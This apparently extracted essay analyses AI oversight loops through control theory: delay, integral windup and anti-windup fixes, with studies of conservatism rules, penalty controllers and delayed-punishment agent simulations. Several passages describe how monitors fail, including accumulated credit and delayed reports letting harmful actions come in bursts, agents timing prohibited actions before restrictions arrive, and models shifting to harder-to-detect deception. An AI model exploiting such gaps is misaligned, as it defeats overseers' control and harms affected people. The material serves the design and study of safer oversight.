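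Some developers want a separate penalty weight for every situation the agent might be in, so that the weight is high near a cliff and zero on open ground. A neural network can learn these weights, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillation worse. The network tends to assign high weights to safe places near a hazard as well. Then, as the policy changes and the agent stops visiting the hazard, the weight learned for the hazard itself can fall, which gives the agent a reason to go back.

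### Keeping a language model near its reference

Developers of language models use the same device for a different purpose. When they train a model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for moving too far from a reference model, because it may otherwise drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well. The reference is often the model as it was before this training. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The divergence is the regulated level, and a penalty weight multiplies it in the objective.

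Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, trains a model that answers questions about images and videos by using tools to zoom, track objects and read text. The controller aims for a divergence of 0.15 and tries to keep it between 0.10 and 0.20. After each training step it multiplies the weight by

1 + 0.30 e + 0.05 S + 0.10 Δe

where e is the smoothed divergence minus 0.15, S is the running sum of e, within a cap, and Δe is the change in e since the last step. Zhou calls these the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

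However, the rule multiplies the previous weight, so the weight accumulates every term in this expression. The 0.30 term acts as integral control on the logarithm of the weight, and the 0.05 term accumulates the error twice, which adds another quarter-cycle of lag. The 0.10 term provides the damping that the proportional term provides in Stooke and colleagues' controller. Copying gains from one kind of controller to the other would produce a very different control loop.

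Zhou reports that these gains brought the divergence to its target in under 200 steps with less than 10% overshoot. The model also keeps learning after deployment. Over 8,000 updates after deployment, its divergence had a median of about 0.16 and stayed below about 0.19 95% of the time. Without the penalty, divergence rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. The model therefore needed some control on divergence, but a well-chosen fixed weight might have worked too. Zhou also acknowledges that the model may oscillate when its inputs change abruptly.

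During this later learning, the reference is a slow average of the model's recent versions. A penalty on the distance to this moving reference limits how fast the model drifts, but the model could still end up far from where it began. Zhou therefore also describes a limit of 0.2 on divergence from a frozen copy.

### How smoothing adds lag

The divergence in a single batch is noisy, so Zhou's controller uses a moving average. Each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new reading. If the divergence jumps from 0.15 to 0.25 and stays there, the model is immediately outside the band, which ends at 0.20. The average is only 0.16 after one step and takes seven steps to pass 0.20.

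If a running average keeps a share s of its old value at each step, its readings are s/(1 − s) steps old on average.

| Share kept at each step | Average age of the readings, steps | Steps to show half of a sudden change | Random noise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (Zhou, all terms) | 9 | 7 | 23% |
| 0.95 (Stooke and colleagues, proportional term) | 19 | 14 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 69 | 7% |

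For slow swings, smoothing affects the loop like a delay equal to the average age of the data being averaged. For fast swings, it is less destabilizing than a real delay because it also weakens the controller's response to them. In the spring equation with A = 0.1 and a = 0.01, no amount of smoothing makes the swings grow, although a delay of 11.5 rounds does. With A = 0.02, the swings grow once the average age passes 2.1 rounds, which is about the same limit as for a delay. Zhou's nine steps would be far above the limit for a loop with so little friction.

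Smoothing only some of the terms can avoid much of this. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare how often language models of very different sizes deceived when all had diverged equally from their references. A fixed penalty weight gives different divergences at different sizes, so they used a controller like that of Stooke and colleagues, with a target divergence of 0.15. They report that it tracked the target without oscillation or overshoot. The model always trained on outputs from one update earlier, and they did not test longer lags.

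The controller smooths only the derivative term, keeping 99% of the old average at each update. The readings in that average have a mean age of about 99 updates, in a training run of at most about 500, so the term can respond only to slow trends. If the divergence jumped by 0.1, the unsmoothed proportional term would immediately raise the weight by 0.5, while the derivative term would add only 0.05.

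## Windup when correction has no effect

A penalty weight that adds up past error can go wrong even when every reading is current. If the regulator saturates, meaning that a stronger command has no further effect, the sum still grows for as long as the error lasts. Engineers call this build-up windup, and the regulator can't respond properly again until the excess has been removed from the sum.

### A heater at full power

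In this example, an electric heater under integral control has a set point of 18°C. The controller raises its power command by 10 percentage points an hour for every degree the room is too cold, and lowers it at the same rate for every degree too warm. The heater normally needs 70% power to hold 18°C, and each extra 5 points warm the room by one degree. To exclude delay, we assume the thermometer is up to date and the room reaches its new temperature at once.

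Someone leaves a window open, which makes the room 9 degrees colder at any given power. Holding 18°C would now take 115% power. The heater soon reaches its 100% limit, and the room stays at 15°C while the command keeps climbing by 30 percentage points an hour. After six hours at full power, the command is 280%.

When someone closes the window, full power takes the room to 24°C. The command now falls by 60 points an hour, but the heater doesn't turn down until the command drops below 100%, which takes three hours.

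Those three hours at six degrees too warm cancel the six hours at three degrees too cold. An accumulator returns to an earlier value only when errors in one direction have offset errors in the other. Once the heater is at full power, the gain makes no difference, because a controller with twice the gain would both raise and lower its command twice as fast. Lowering the gain can stabilize a delayed loop, but it does little to reduce windup.

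Åström and Murray simulate the same problem in a car's cruise control. The car meets a hill so steep that it slows down even with the throttle fully open. It regains its target speed about 20 seconds later, but by then the controller's command is well above the throttle's limit, so the throttle stays fully open. The car goes too fast, and its speed takes another 15 seconds to settle.

### How delay adds to windup

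Windup requires an accumulator and saturation, but not delay. A regulator that responds only to the present error can't wind up, because its command falls as soon as the error does. An outside observer can distinguish windup from the effects of delay because windup's overshoot lasts longer after a longer fault, whereas overshoot from a delayed reading depends on how much the level changes during the delay.

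Delay makes windup worse because error keeps accumulating after someone has fixed the fault. Suppose the thermometer's readings arrive half an hour late. After the window closes, it shows 15°C for another half hour, and the command climbs to 295% before it starts to fall. The room then stays at 24°C for three and three-quarter hours instead of three. An oversight system has the same problem if reports of old violations keep arriving after developers have fixed the cause.

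### Saturation in a penalty rule

Saturation is harder to notice in training, where a penalty weight λ can rise without limit. With the rescaling that Stooke and colleagues use, the cost's share of each update is λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 99 to 999 increases this share only from 0.99 to 0.999, which hardly changes what the policy learns. But λ then takes about ten times as long to return to 1 as it would from 99.

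The delivery robot from the earlier example has a limit of one collision per hundred trips and a weight that changes by 0.5 times the excess after each batch. A faulty sensor starts to record 20 collisions per hundred trips, whatever the robot does. The weight rises by 9.5 per batch, passing 99 after about 10 batches and 999 after about 105. A developer then fixes the sensor.

By now the robot has learned to stay in the depot, where it has no collisions. Since the collision rate can't go below zero, the weight can fall by at most 0.5 per batch. It would need 196 batches to fall from 99 to 1, but it needs 1,996 to fall from 999, so a fault that lasted 105 batches causes nearly 2,000 batches of over-restriction. For the first 1,800 of those, reward makes up 1% or less of each update, so the robot has little reason to leave the depot.

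A stricter limit slows the recovery further. If the designer allows one collision per thousand trips, the weight can fall only a tenth as fast. The weight would also climb in the same way without a sensor fault if no policy could meet the limit. The rule that Stooke and colleagues use doesn't prevent this, because it has a floor at zero but no ceiling.

### Credit from good behaviour

Windup can also make a regulator too lenient. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a panel of weaker AI models to restrain a stronger agent. The agent rates how useful each possible action would be, and the panel scores the same actions. A penalty then measures how far the panel's scores for an action differ from its scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest value of

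usefulness − s × penalty

where s is the conservatism setting. At s = 0 the panel has no influence, and above some safe level the agent always takes the default. After each action, s changes by

step size × (loss − target)

The loss measures the harm done, from 0 to 1, and the target is the average loss that the designer will accept.

This is integral control again. With a target of 5%, an action with a loss of 1 raises s by 0.95 times the step size, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05 times the step size. The general rule sets no lower limit on s, so after 1,000 harmless actions s has fallen by 50 times the step size, and restoring it takes 53 actions in a row with a loss of 1.

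This could happen if the agent spent a long time on tasks that offered no way to do harm. The losses would be zero whatever the value of s, so s would keep falling without affecting them. When riskier tasks arrived, s would be much too low. If it had fallen below zero, the formula would turn the penalty into a bonus. The system would then favour actions that the panel scored very differently from the safe default, even if the agent had not planned any of this.

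### What a bound on the average allows

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss. If each loss is reported at most D actions late, then after t + 1 actions the average is no more than

target + ((safe level − start) / step size + D + 1) / (t + 1)

where "start" is the initial value of s. The proof adds up all the changes to s, which shows that the total loss beyond the target equals the total rise in s divided by the step size. But s can't rise far past the safe level, because the agent then takes the default and the losses stop. With prompt feedback, s can pass that level by at most one step size. With late feedback, it can pass by up to D + 1 step sizes, because reports of earlier losses are still coming in.

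The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It assumes that the default never causes a loss and that the panel can tell every other action apart from the default.

Delay therefore adds at most D losses in total to the bound, however long the run is. Suppose s starts at 0, the safe level is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the target is 5%. After 100 actions, the bound is 16% with prompt feedback and 36% with a delay of 20 actions. After 10,000 actions, the bounds are 5.1% and 5.3%.

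Overman and Bayati tested the rule with prompt feedback on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that record ethical violations such as lying and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 formed the panel. Each result in the table averages ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
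|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates ended fairly close to their targets. Overman and Bayati suggest that the rates in the 5% runs of the first game were slightly high because 100 steps were too few. In a separate code-review test, targets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% produced rates of 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7%, 14.0%, 17.0% and 21.0%.

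The game runs were also too short for much credit to build up. With their step size of 0.1 and a 5% target, even 100 harmless actions in a row would lower s by only 0.5, and six losses would raise it back.

An average also doesn't show when the losses happened. Suppose s starts at the safe level, and the agent causes 53 losses in a row after 1,000 harmless actions. The average loss is then 5.03%, while the bound allows 5.09%, so the whole burst is within the guarantee.

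Delay can also produce bursts of harmful actions. Suppose every situation offers a tempting harmful action with a loss of 1, and the agent takes it whenever s is below the safe level. With prompt feedback and a 5% target, the rule settles into a repeating pattern of one loss followed by 19 harmless actions. If every report arrives 20 actions late, the repeating pattern becomes 22 losses in a row followed by 418 harmless actions, which also averages exactly 5%.

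Timing hardly matters for some harms, but 22 unauthorised payments in a row could empty an account before the first report arrives. A designer who wants to limit bursts needs a separate rule, such as a cap on unreviewed actions.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions as well. One catastrophe in 10,000 actions is a rate of 0.01%, far below any target they tested. The rule would raise s by less than one step size in response.

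### A floor or a ceiling

The simplest cure for windup is to limit the accumulator. The table shows what happens to the heater after the window closes, with no limit on the command and with a limit of 100%. The thermometer is up to date in both cases.

| Hours after the window closes | Command, no ceiling | Room | Command, with ceiling | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280% | 24.0°C | 100% | 24.0°C |
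| 0.5 | 250% | 24.0°C | 81% | 20.2°C |
| 1 | 220% | 24.0°C | 74% | 18.8°C |
| 2 | 160% | 24.0°C | 71% | 18.1°C |
| 3 | 100% | 24.0°C | 70% | 18.0°C |
| 4 | 74% | 18.8°C | 70% | 18.0°C |

With the ceiling, the heater starts to turn down immediately. The ceiling doesn't help during the six cold hours before that, because the heater is already running at full power. The University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* lecture likewise explains that all such fixes prevent the overshoot but not the slow response caused by a physical limit.

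A ceiling does not remove the effects of delay either. If the thermometer readings arrive half an hour late, the ceiling shortens the time the room spends at 24°C from three and three-quarter hours to half an hour. But the room then cools past its set point to 15°C before it settles, because the controller is still acting on old readings.

For the delivery robot, a ceiling of 99 on the penalty weight would cut the recovery from 1,996 batches to 196. A ceiling of 19 would cut it to 36, and the cost would still make up 95% of each update at that weight. Stooke and colleagues also suggest adjusting the cost's share directly, between 0 and 1, instead of adjusting the penalty weight. This would make the saturation visible, but they did not test it.

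A floor also limits windup in Overman and Bayati's rule, and they used a floor of zero in the code-review test. With that floor, a safe level of 1 and a step size of 0.1, 11 losses in a row are enough to restore s after a quiet spell of any length. With prompt feedback, the bound on the average still holds, because the floor can only raise s. However, some of the agent's good behaviour no longer counts, so the agent can end up more restricted than the target requires. This may be one reason the code-review rates fell short of the looser targets.

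Limiting the integral term causes a different problem if the limit is too low. According to *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a case study of an underwater vehicle, designers typically reserve 50% to 80% of the actuator's capacity for the integral term. The heater in the example needs 70% of its capacity to hold the room at 18°C. If the integral term were capped at 50% and no other term contributed, the room would settle at 14°C.

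A limit on the running sum can also be too loose. Zhou keeps the sum in the Pixelis controller between −5 and 5, and the penalty weight between 0.001 and 100. A divergence of 0.20, the upper edge of the permitted band, would take the sum from zero to its cap in 100 steps. At the cap, the sum alone raises the weight by 25% per step. If the divergence then fell to 0.10, the lower edge of the band, the sum would keep pushing the weight up for another 94 steps. The main limit on the weight would therefore have to be its own ceiling of 100. Zhou's measured divergence stayed near its target, so the cap on the sum may never have mattered.

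### Forgetting old errors

Another cure is to replace the sum with an average that gradually forgets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that a tight limit and an unsafe starting policy made the sum grow quickly. After each round, they instead set

new average = old average + w × (excess − old average)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. The average can never exceed the largest excess that went into it, and a smaller w makes it forget more slowly.

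In a simulated driving task, the ordinary PID rule often broke the cost limit and its reward was erratic, while the version with the average kept to the limit and earned good reward. (Their printed pseudocode puts a floor on the change, which would let the average rise but never fall. Anyone who copies it would make windup worse.)

The drawback is that a decaying average is not true integral control, so some excess must persist to maintain the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot needs a penalty weight of 3, and the weight is 0.5 times the average excess. That average must then stay at 6 collisions per hundred trips. A higher gain would reduce this excess, but it would also reduce the loop's delay margin.

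### Pausing or correcting the accumulator

The controller can also stop accumulating error while it is saturated, a method called conditional integration. *ControlVAE* (2020) uses this method in a controller that adjusts a penalty weight while a generative model trains. When the weight leaves its permitted range, the controller pauses the integral term.

The pause should block only changes that push the command further out of range. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version that accumulates error only when the command is within its limits. This works in the paper's controllers because a proportional term brings the command back when the error changes sign. The heater has no proportional term, so its command would stop just above 100% and stay there after the window closed, since the pause would also block the errors that should bring it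 down. The standard penalty-weight update is also purely integral, so it could get stuck in the same way.

A hard on/off switch can also cause chattering, in which the controller flips rapidly between pausing and accumulating. *On the equivalence of proportional-integral and proportional-resonant controllers with anti-windup* (2016) recommends a gradual transition if this happens.

Back-calculation, the most common cure in industry, corrects the accumulator continuously. The controller compares the command with what the heater actually delivers, and removes the difference at a rate set by a tracking time:

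change in command per hour = normal change − (command − delivered power) / tracking time

With a tracking time of half an hour, the heater's command levels off at 115% while the window is open, because at that level the correction of 30 points an hour matches the normal rise. After the window closes, the command falls back below 100% in about 12 minutes.

A shorter tracking time speeds up the recovery, and a tracking time of zero amounts to a hard ceiling. But Åström and Murray warn that if the correction is too strong, measurement noise can reset the accumulator when it shouldn't. Engineers often set the tracking time equal to the controller's integral time, which is its proportional gain divided by its integral gain. When Caparroz and colleagues simulated temporary disturbances, the best tracking time was always shorter than the integral time, and for mild saturation an immediate reset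 was best. They add that an immediate reset usually makes the controller worse at following a changed set point.

Back-calculation also requires the designer to know where the limit is. A heater's maximum power is printed on its label, but raising a penalty weight has less and less effect, and the point where it stops helping can change as the policy learns.

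## Whether the results hold for agents that learn and anticipate

A heater can't learn that its thermostat is slow, but an AI agent might. The results on delay, margins and windup all come from equations with a fixed rule for how the level responds to a correction. To apply them to an AI agent, a designer has to assume three things:

- Near its usual behaviour, the agent responds roughly in proportion to a change in its reward or restrictions.
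- The gain and the delay stay steady for long enough to measure.
- The agent reacts to the signal, and neither predicts it nor influences it.

Any of these assumptions can fail, but if they all hold, the loop behaves near its set point like the delayed-correction equation or one of its variants, and limits such as π/2 apply.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in behaviour

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a strong reason to doubt that agents respond in proportion to changes in reward. Suppose a coding agent can do a job carefully, for a long-run value of 10.0, or hastily, for 10.1. A penalty on haste has no effect at 0.09 but makes the agent careful every time at 0.11.

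Optimal long-run values change smoothly with the rewards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But the agent takes the action with the highest value, and that choice can jump when two values are nearly equal. Xu expects near-ties to be common in language models, because many different answers can earn about the same reward. An agent that jumps this way responds to a gradual penalty as if it were a hard cutoff, so its behavior oscillates with any feedback delay.

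Xu also offers a remedy. Entropy regularisation, which many training algorithms use, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. In a single choice between two actions, the agent then picks haste with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

where g is the value of haste minus the value of care, and τ is the weight on the bonus. The response is steepest at a tie, where its slope is 1/(4τ). At τ = 0.1, raising the penalty from 0.09 to 0.11 lowers the probability of haste from 52.5% to 47.5%. At τ = 0.001, the same change lowers it from almost 100% to almost zero. A gentle response therefore requires an agent that often picks the worse action.

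Variety among tasks also smooths the agent's response to a penalty. If haste is worth an extra 0.1 on some jobs and 0.5 or 2 on others, a rising penalty changes the agent's behaviour on a few jobs at a time. I expect this to help less when thousands of copies of one model do nearly identical jobs, since they would all switch at about the same penalty.

### Whether gain and delay stay steady

An agent's gain can change whenever it learns, and a developer may replace the model overnight. Even a frozen model can respond differently to the same situation. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested language models in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next one up the chain, and shipments typically take two weeks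 to arrive. The game resembles Meadows's car dealer, but with four delayed loops in a row.

Each model ran 30 times under identical conditions. With GPT-5 mini in every role, the average cost was 3,927 and the worst run cost 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, the figures were 1,585 and 2,847. Qwen's orders varied more between runs as the game went on, although customer demand was the same every time.

Long and colleagues blame the model's underlying policy, which overreacts to shortages and neglects goods already on their way. Random sampling of the model's answers doesn't seem to be the main cause, because taking the most common of 10 or even 100 sampled orders didn't help. A gain measured in one run could therefore be a poor guide to the gain in the next.

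A rough measurement of the gain is enough for a designer if it covers the worst runs as well as the average, because a loop with kT = 0.5 stays stable even if its gain triples. For a model with frozen weights, developers also know when each update happens and can measure the gain again afterwards. The gain is harder to measure in an agent that learns from every correction, because it may change before the measurement is finished.

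### A model of delayed punishment

Itkin comes closest to testing the classical results on such agents. The model describes a population in which agents gain from defying a rule but face punishment based on an old alarm:

x′(t) = x(t) (1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − T))]

Here x is the share of agents who defy the rule, a is what each gains by defying it, C is what an agent loses when punished, and p is the probability of punishment. Defiance spreads while the gain is larger than the expected loss from punishment. The factor x(1 − x) keeps the share between 0 and 1. The same equation could describe a single agent, with x as the share of its actions that break the rule.

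The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − c)))

The alarm threshold is c, and s is the sharpness of the response. With a low s, punishment becomes gradually more likely as defiance spreads, while a high s makes the response close to a hard cutoff.

The population is in balance when p = a/C, because the expected punishment then exactly cancels the gain. Let x* be the share of defiant agents at that point. Small deviations from it follow the basic delayed equation, with a gain of s a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C). Setting the gain times the delay to π/2 gives the critical delay:

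T = π / (2 s a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C))

Itkin's worked example uses a = 2, C = 7, s = 10 and c = 0.72. The balance point is then x* = 0.63, the gain is 3.34, and the critical delay is 0.47 in the model's units of time. When Itkin solved the full equation numerically, steady oscillations began at this delay. Doubling the sharpness would shorten the critical delay to 0.25.

Itkin also writes that a larger gain from defiance shortens the critical delay, but the formula doesn't always give that result. With the other values unchanged, raising a from 3 to 5 lengthens the critical delay from 0.43 to 0.72. When a is close to C, the population balances only if punishment is almost certain. The S-curve is nearly flat there, so further defiance barely changes the punishment and the feedback gain is low.

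### Why the oscillations stay bounded

The share of defiant agents can't go below 0 or above 1, so the swings could never grow without limit. Itkin proves something more useful, which is that they start from zero and grow gradually as the delay passes its critical value. Near that value, the size R of a swing approximately follows

R′ = αR + βR³

The growth rate α comes from the linear equation and is positive just above the critical delay. The number β depends on how the response curves away from a straight line. If β is negative, the swings stop growing at R = √(α/|β|), which is small when the loop is barely unstable. If β were positive, the loop could jump to large swings, and a big enough disturbance could start them even below the critical delay.

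To find the sign of β, Itkin expands the equation to third order around the balance point and isolates the part that oscillates. This gives β as a positive number times (a/C − 1) times a second factor. The term (a/C − 1) is negative because a balance point exists only if a is less than C. The second factor is positive because it is the sum of a quadratic expression, which Itkin shows is never negative, and 10π x*(1 − x*), which is positive when the balance point is inside the range. So β is negative for every S-curve of this form with such a balance point. A numerical check on a grid of 54,000 parameter combinations found no exception.

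The proof covers only delays near the critical value. In Itkin's numerical solutions at 1.5 times the critical delay, sharp responses produced swings that nearly reached 0 and 1, so a bounded oscillation can still include periods when almost every agent defies the rule.

### 240 agents and a late alarm

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities for 500 steps. At each step, an agent acts loyally, moderately or radically. More radical actions pay more but cost more if punishment follows. The alarm averages the agents' activity, and the chance of punishment depends on what the alarm was some number of steps ago. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

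- Fixed agents act radically 8% of the time, whatever happens.
- Reactive agents follow a threshold rule that uses the late alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and any punishment they have just received. They remember nothing else.
- Learning agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. The table covers 36 situations, and the agent updates it after every step.

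The next table gives the percentage of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", with 50 runs for each combination.

| Delay, steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radical agents went above 40% at least once in the second half of the run. The term doesn't imply endless growth, and the average share over that half never exceeded 30%. The fixed agents, which serve as a control, ignore the alarm and rarely act radically, so their zeros are expected.

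Reactive agents became unstable abruptly as the delay grew. At a delay of two steps, 90% of runs were stable, but at three steps 62% were runaway. Learning agents got worse gradually. Itkin suggests that random exploration, the option of acting moderately and the spread of agents across a network all blur the equation's sharp threshold. An institution near its limit might therefore see slowly worsening swings that look much like ordinary fluctuations.

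Sharper punishment made runaways more common, as the formula predicts. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate rose from 16% at a sharpness of 3 to 64% at a sharpness of 40. The largest increase, from 28% to 52%, came between sharpnesses of 7 and 10. These results support the predicted direction of the effect but not the formula's exact values, because the simulation's steps don't correspond to the equation's units of time.

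### Why memory helped

Reactive agents defy the rule as soon as the alarm drops, tend to do so together, and are punished only after the alarm catches up. A learning agent's table averages the outcomes of many earlier choices, and each new outcome moves an estimate only a tenth of the way toward that outcome. Punishments that followed earlier quiet periods therefore still discourage defiance during the next one. The agent responds less strongly to any single reading, which in control terms means a lower gain.

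The table doesn't record the agent's recent actions, so the agent can't work out how much punishment is already on its way. The agent lacks the kind of memory that let the planner stop on time when the satiety signal was late.

Itkin's explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate memory. Learning agents also took a random action 8% of the time, which could break up synchronised swings. Giving reactive agents the same randomness would show how much of the benefit comes from memory. When there was no delay, learning agents did worse than reactive agents. Only about 42% of their runs were stable, compared with all of the runs with reactive agents.

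Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how strongly to punish and was rewarded for keeping the radical share low without using much force. At a delay of six steps, the runaway rate was 32% with a fixed regulator (16 of 50 runs) and 20% with the learning one (10 of 50), but the confidence interval is compatible with no effect. The rate of smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. Both regulators used the same late alarm, so the learning one had no fresher information.

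### A regulator that is both late and wrong

In practice, a monitor can be inaccurate as well as late. Itkin's *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) adds a classifier that sometimes mislabels harmless, productive and dangerous content. Its 1,400 runs combine seven delays with four error patterns, one of which has no errors.

In this model, delay and labeling errors caused separate harms, so reducing one wouldn't prevent the harm from the other. The runaway rate was 6% at delays of up to four steps, 16% at six and 30% at eight, and the pattern of errors made almost no difference to it. A second score combined the cost of enforcement with missed danger and wrongful suppression among the agents who link communities. Frequent false alarms roughly doubled this score, from 0.043 to 0.092, and the increase was about the same at every delay.

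However, this separation is partly built into the model. The alarm averages the agents' true actions, so the classifier's errors barely enter the delayed loop. These errors mainly change how severely the regulator treats certain well-connected agents. In many oversight systems, the classifier's flags would be the alarm. False flags would then trigger corrections and missed violations would weaken them, so the two problems might not stay separate.

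The companion study also included a regulator that learned how strongly to target those agents. At every delay tested, it settled on about the same level whether the labels were perfect or produced many false alarms. It never learned to target less strongly because its reward counted false alarms but not the extra harm from punishing wrongly flagged agents more severely.

Both studies are by a single author and use agents with small tables and three possible actions. Neither uses language models. The runaway rates also depend on the threshold Itkin chose for counting a run as a runaway. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, lowering the threshold from 40% to 30% would make every run a runaway, while raising it to 50% would cut the rate to 64%. The ranking of the three kinds of agent stayed the same across these thresholds and on a denser network, so it is better supported than any of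 the individual percentages.

### When an agent expects the penalty

None of Itkin's agents explicitly predicts the alarm, but a more capable agent might, and this is the strongest objection to treating an agent as purely reactive. Like the planner with the late satiety signal, such an agent could allow for penalties that haven't arrived yet and stop early. The loop could then be stable at a delay that would destabilise a reactive agent.

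But an agent that could do this won't necessarily do it. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people playing the Beer Game didn't fully count stock they had ordered but not yet received. Language models made the same mistake, which is also one of the faults Long and colleagues found. The reactive description is a reasonable starting point for agents like these.

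Anticipation can also cause overreaction. Joo and colleagues warned language models that a typhoon might close the port supplying their chain. The first warning came six days before the possible closure and put the chance at 50%. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Orders took four days to arrive, so the agents had to act before they knew whether the port would close.

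A three-day closure would cut off about 12 units, so a simple rule would add 6 units to the importer's target stock after the first warning. The language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a comparison chain that followed this kind of rule. Most of the models also stocked up at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port didn't supply directly.

On average, the warnings raised costs in all four language-model chains, and the increase was statistically significant in two of them. Even when the port closed, warnings didn't measurably reduce these chains' costs. But the best conventional ordering rule did slightly better with warnings than without. So advance information helps only if the agent responds to it by about the right amount.

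An agent that expects a restriction to arrive late may also have a reason to concentrate prohibited actions before it arrives. A harsher restriction doesn't remove this reason if the agent keeps what it has already gained. The classical limits don't cover this case, because the agent is choosing when to act based on the delay. Measurements of how it behaved before it learned about the delay could be badly misleading.

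An agent may also influence the signal, as Metoyer's agents could by resetting their own needs. Xu discusses language models that cheated under a weak reward and then, after developers patched the reward, shifted to deception that was harder to detect. In such cases, the classical results can still describe how the signal behaves, but they can't establish whether it still tracks the behaviour that matters.

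### Estimating stability without a model

All these assumptions can fail, so it would be useful to measure how close a loop is to instability without relying on them. One candidate is the autocorrelation that van Beers and colleagues measured in drones. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) explains that, in the simplest case, if a deviation shrinks at a rate r and readings are a time h apart, the correlation between consecutive readings is exp(−rh). This correlation approaches 1 as recovery slows.

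Van Beers and colleagues applied this to rotor speeds, using 500 readings a second. They removed slow trends, calculated the correlation over 0.6-second windows, and took the median for each rotor in each flight.

| Blade damage | Chance that a damaged drone's value is higher | 95% confidence interval | Typical rise, as a share of the normal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 54–63% | 0.26 |
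| 15% | 76% | 72–80% | 1.14 |

(The normal spread is the range of the middle half of the values from undamaged drones.)

At 10% damage, the typical rise was small compared with ordinary variation, so a single flight would be weak evidence of damage. The increase wasn't statistically significant when the 10% damage was to a front rotor, but when it was to a rear rotor, the chance in the second column was 64%. The rear rotors carry more load because the battery sits at the back, and the method detected this difference without any model of the drone. Across the 247 flights, the signal rose as damage increased, but none of the flights ended in a crash, so they don't show how reliably the signal would predict a particular crash.

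The signal has to be compared with a record of normal behaviour, and it doesn't show how close the loop is to instability or what is causing the problem. Van Beers and colleagues add that someone must find a quantity that reflects the loop's stability and measure it accurately and often enough.

Delayed loops have a further complication because they become unstable by oscillating. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* warns that, before this kind of transition, correlations between readings further apart may rise or fall. For the basic delayed loop with small random disturbances, we can calculate them exactly. If two readings are a time u apart, and u is no longer than the delay T, their correlation is

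cos(ku) − sin(ku) cos(kT) / (1 + sin(kT))

A similar calculation covers longer gaps. In the table, the delay and the disturbances stay fixed while the gain increases towards the limit of kT = 1.57.

| kT | Correlation, readings T/10 apart | Readings T apart | Readings 2T apart | Variance, compared with kT = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.29 | −0.41 | 1.0 |
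| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | −0.93 | 5.6 |

As the system nears the stability limit, the correlation between neighbouring readings barely changes if there are ten readings per delay. With one reading per delay it falls, which someone using the drone method might mistake for an improvement. The clearest sign is the correlation between readings two delays apart, which falls towards −1 because a full oscillation near the limit lasts about four delays, putting those readings on opposite sides of the set point.

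The variance gives a later warning because it hardly changes until the loop is close to its limit. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found something similar in experiments on a system that began to oscillate. The variance stayed near zero almost until the onset, while autocorrelation rose gradually. However, *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) reports earlier work in which both rose well before the instability, so the best indicator depends on the system. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (2026) suggests also watching for irregular cycles that become larger and more regular.

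To use any of this on an AI system, a developer would first need to log the regulated level several times per delay. Van Beers and colleagues recommend measuring the signal from the controller to the system, which in an oversight loop might be the penalty weight or the number of permissions the regulator has revoked. The developer would also need a baseline from a version of the loop with a wide margin. A good check would be to lengthen the delay in a safe test and see whether the chosen signal changes as expected.

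The record must also be long enough to give a reliable estimate. If that takes about fifty swings, which is only a rough guess, a loop with a 30-minute delay would need about four days of data. A loop with a one-day delay would need 200 days, and the model, its tasks and its rules would probably all change in that time. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* lists changing outside conditions, statistical artefacts and the choice of measurement window as practical difficulties.

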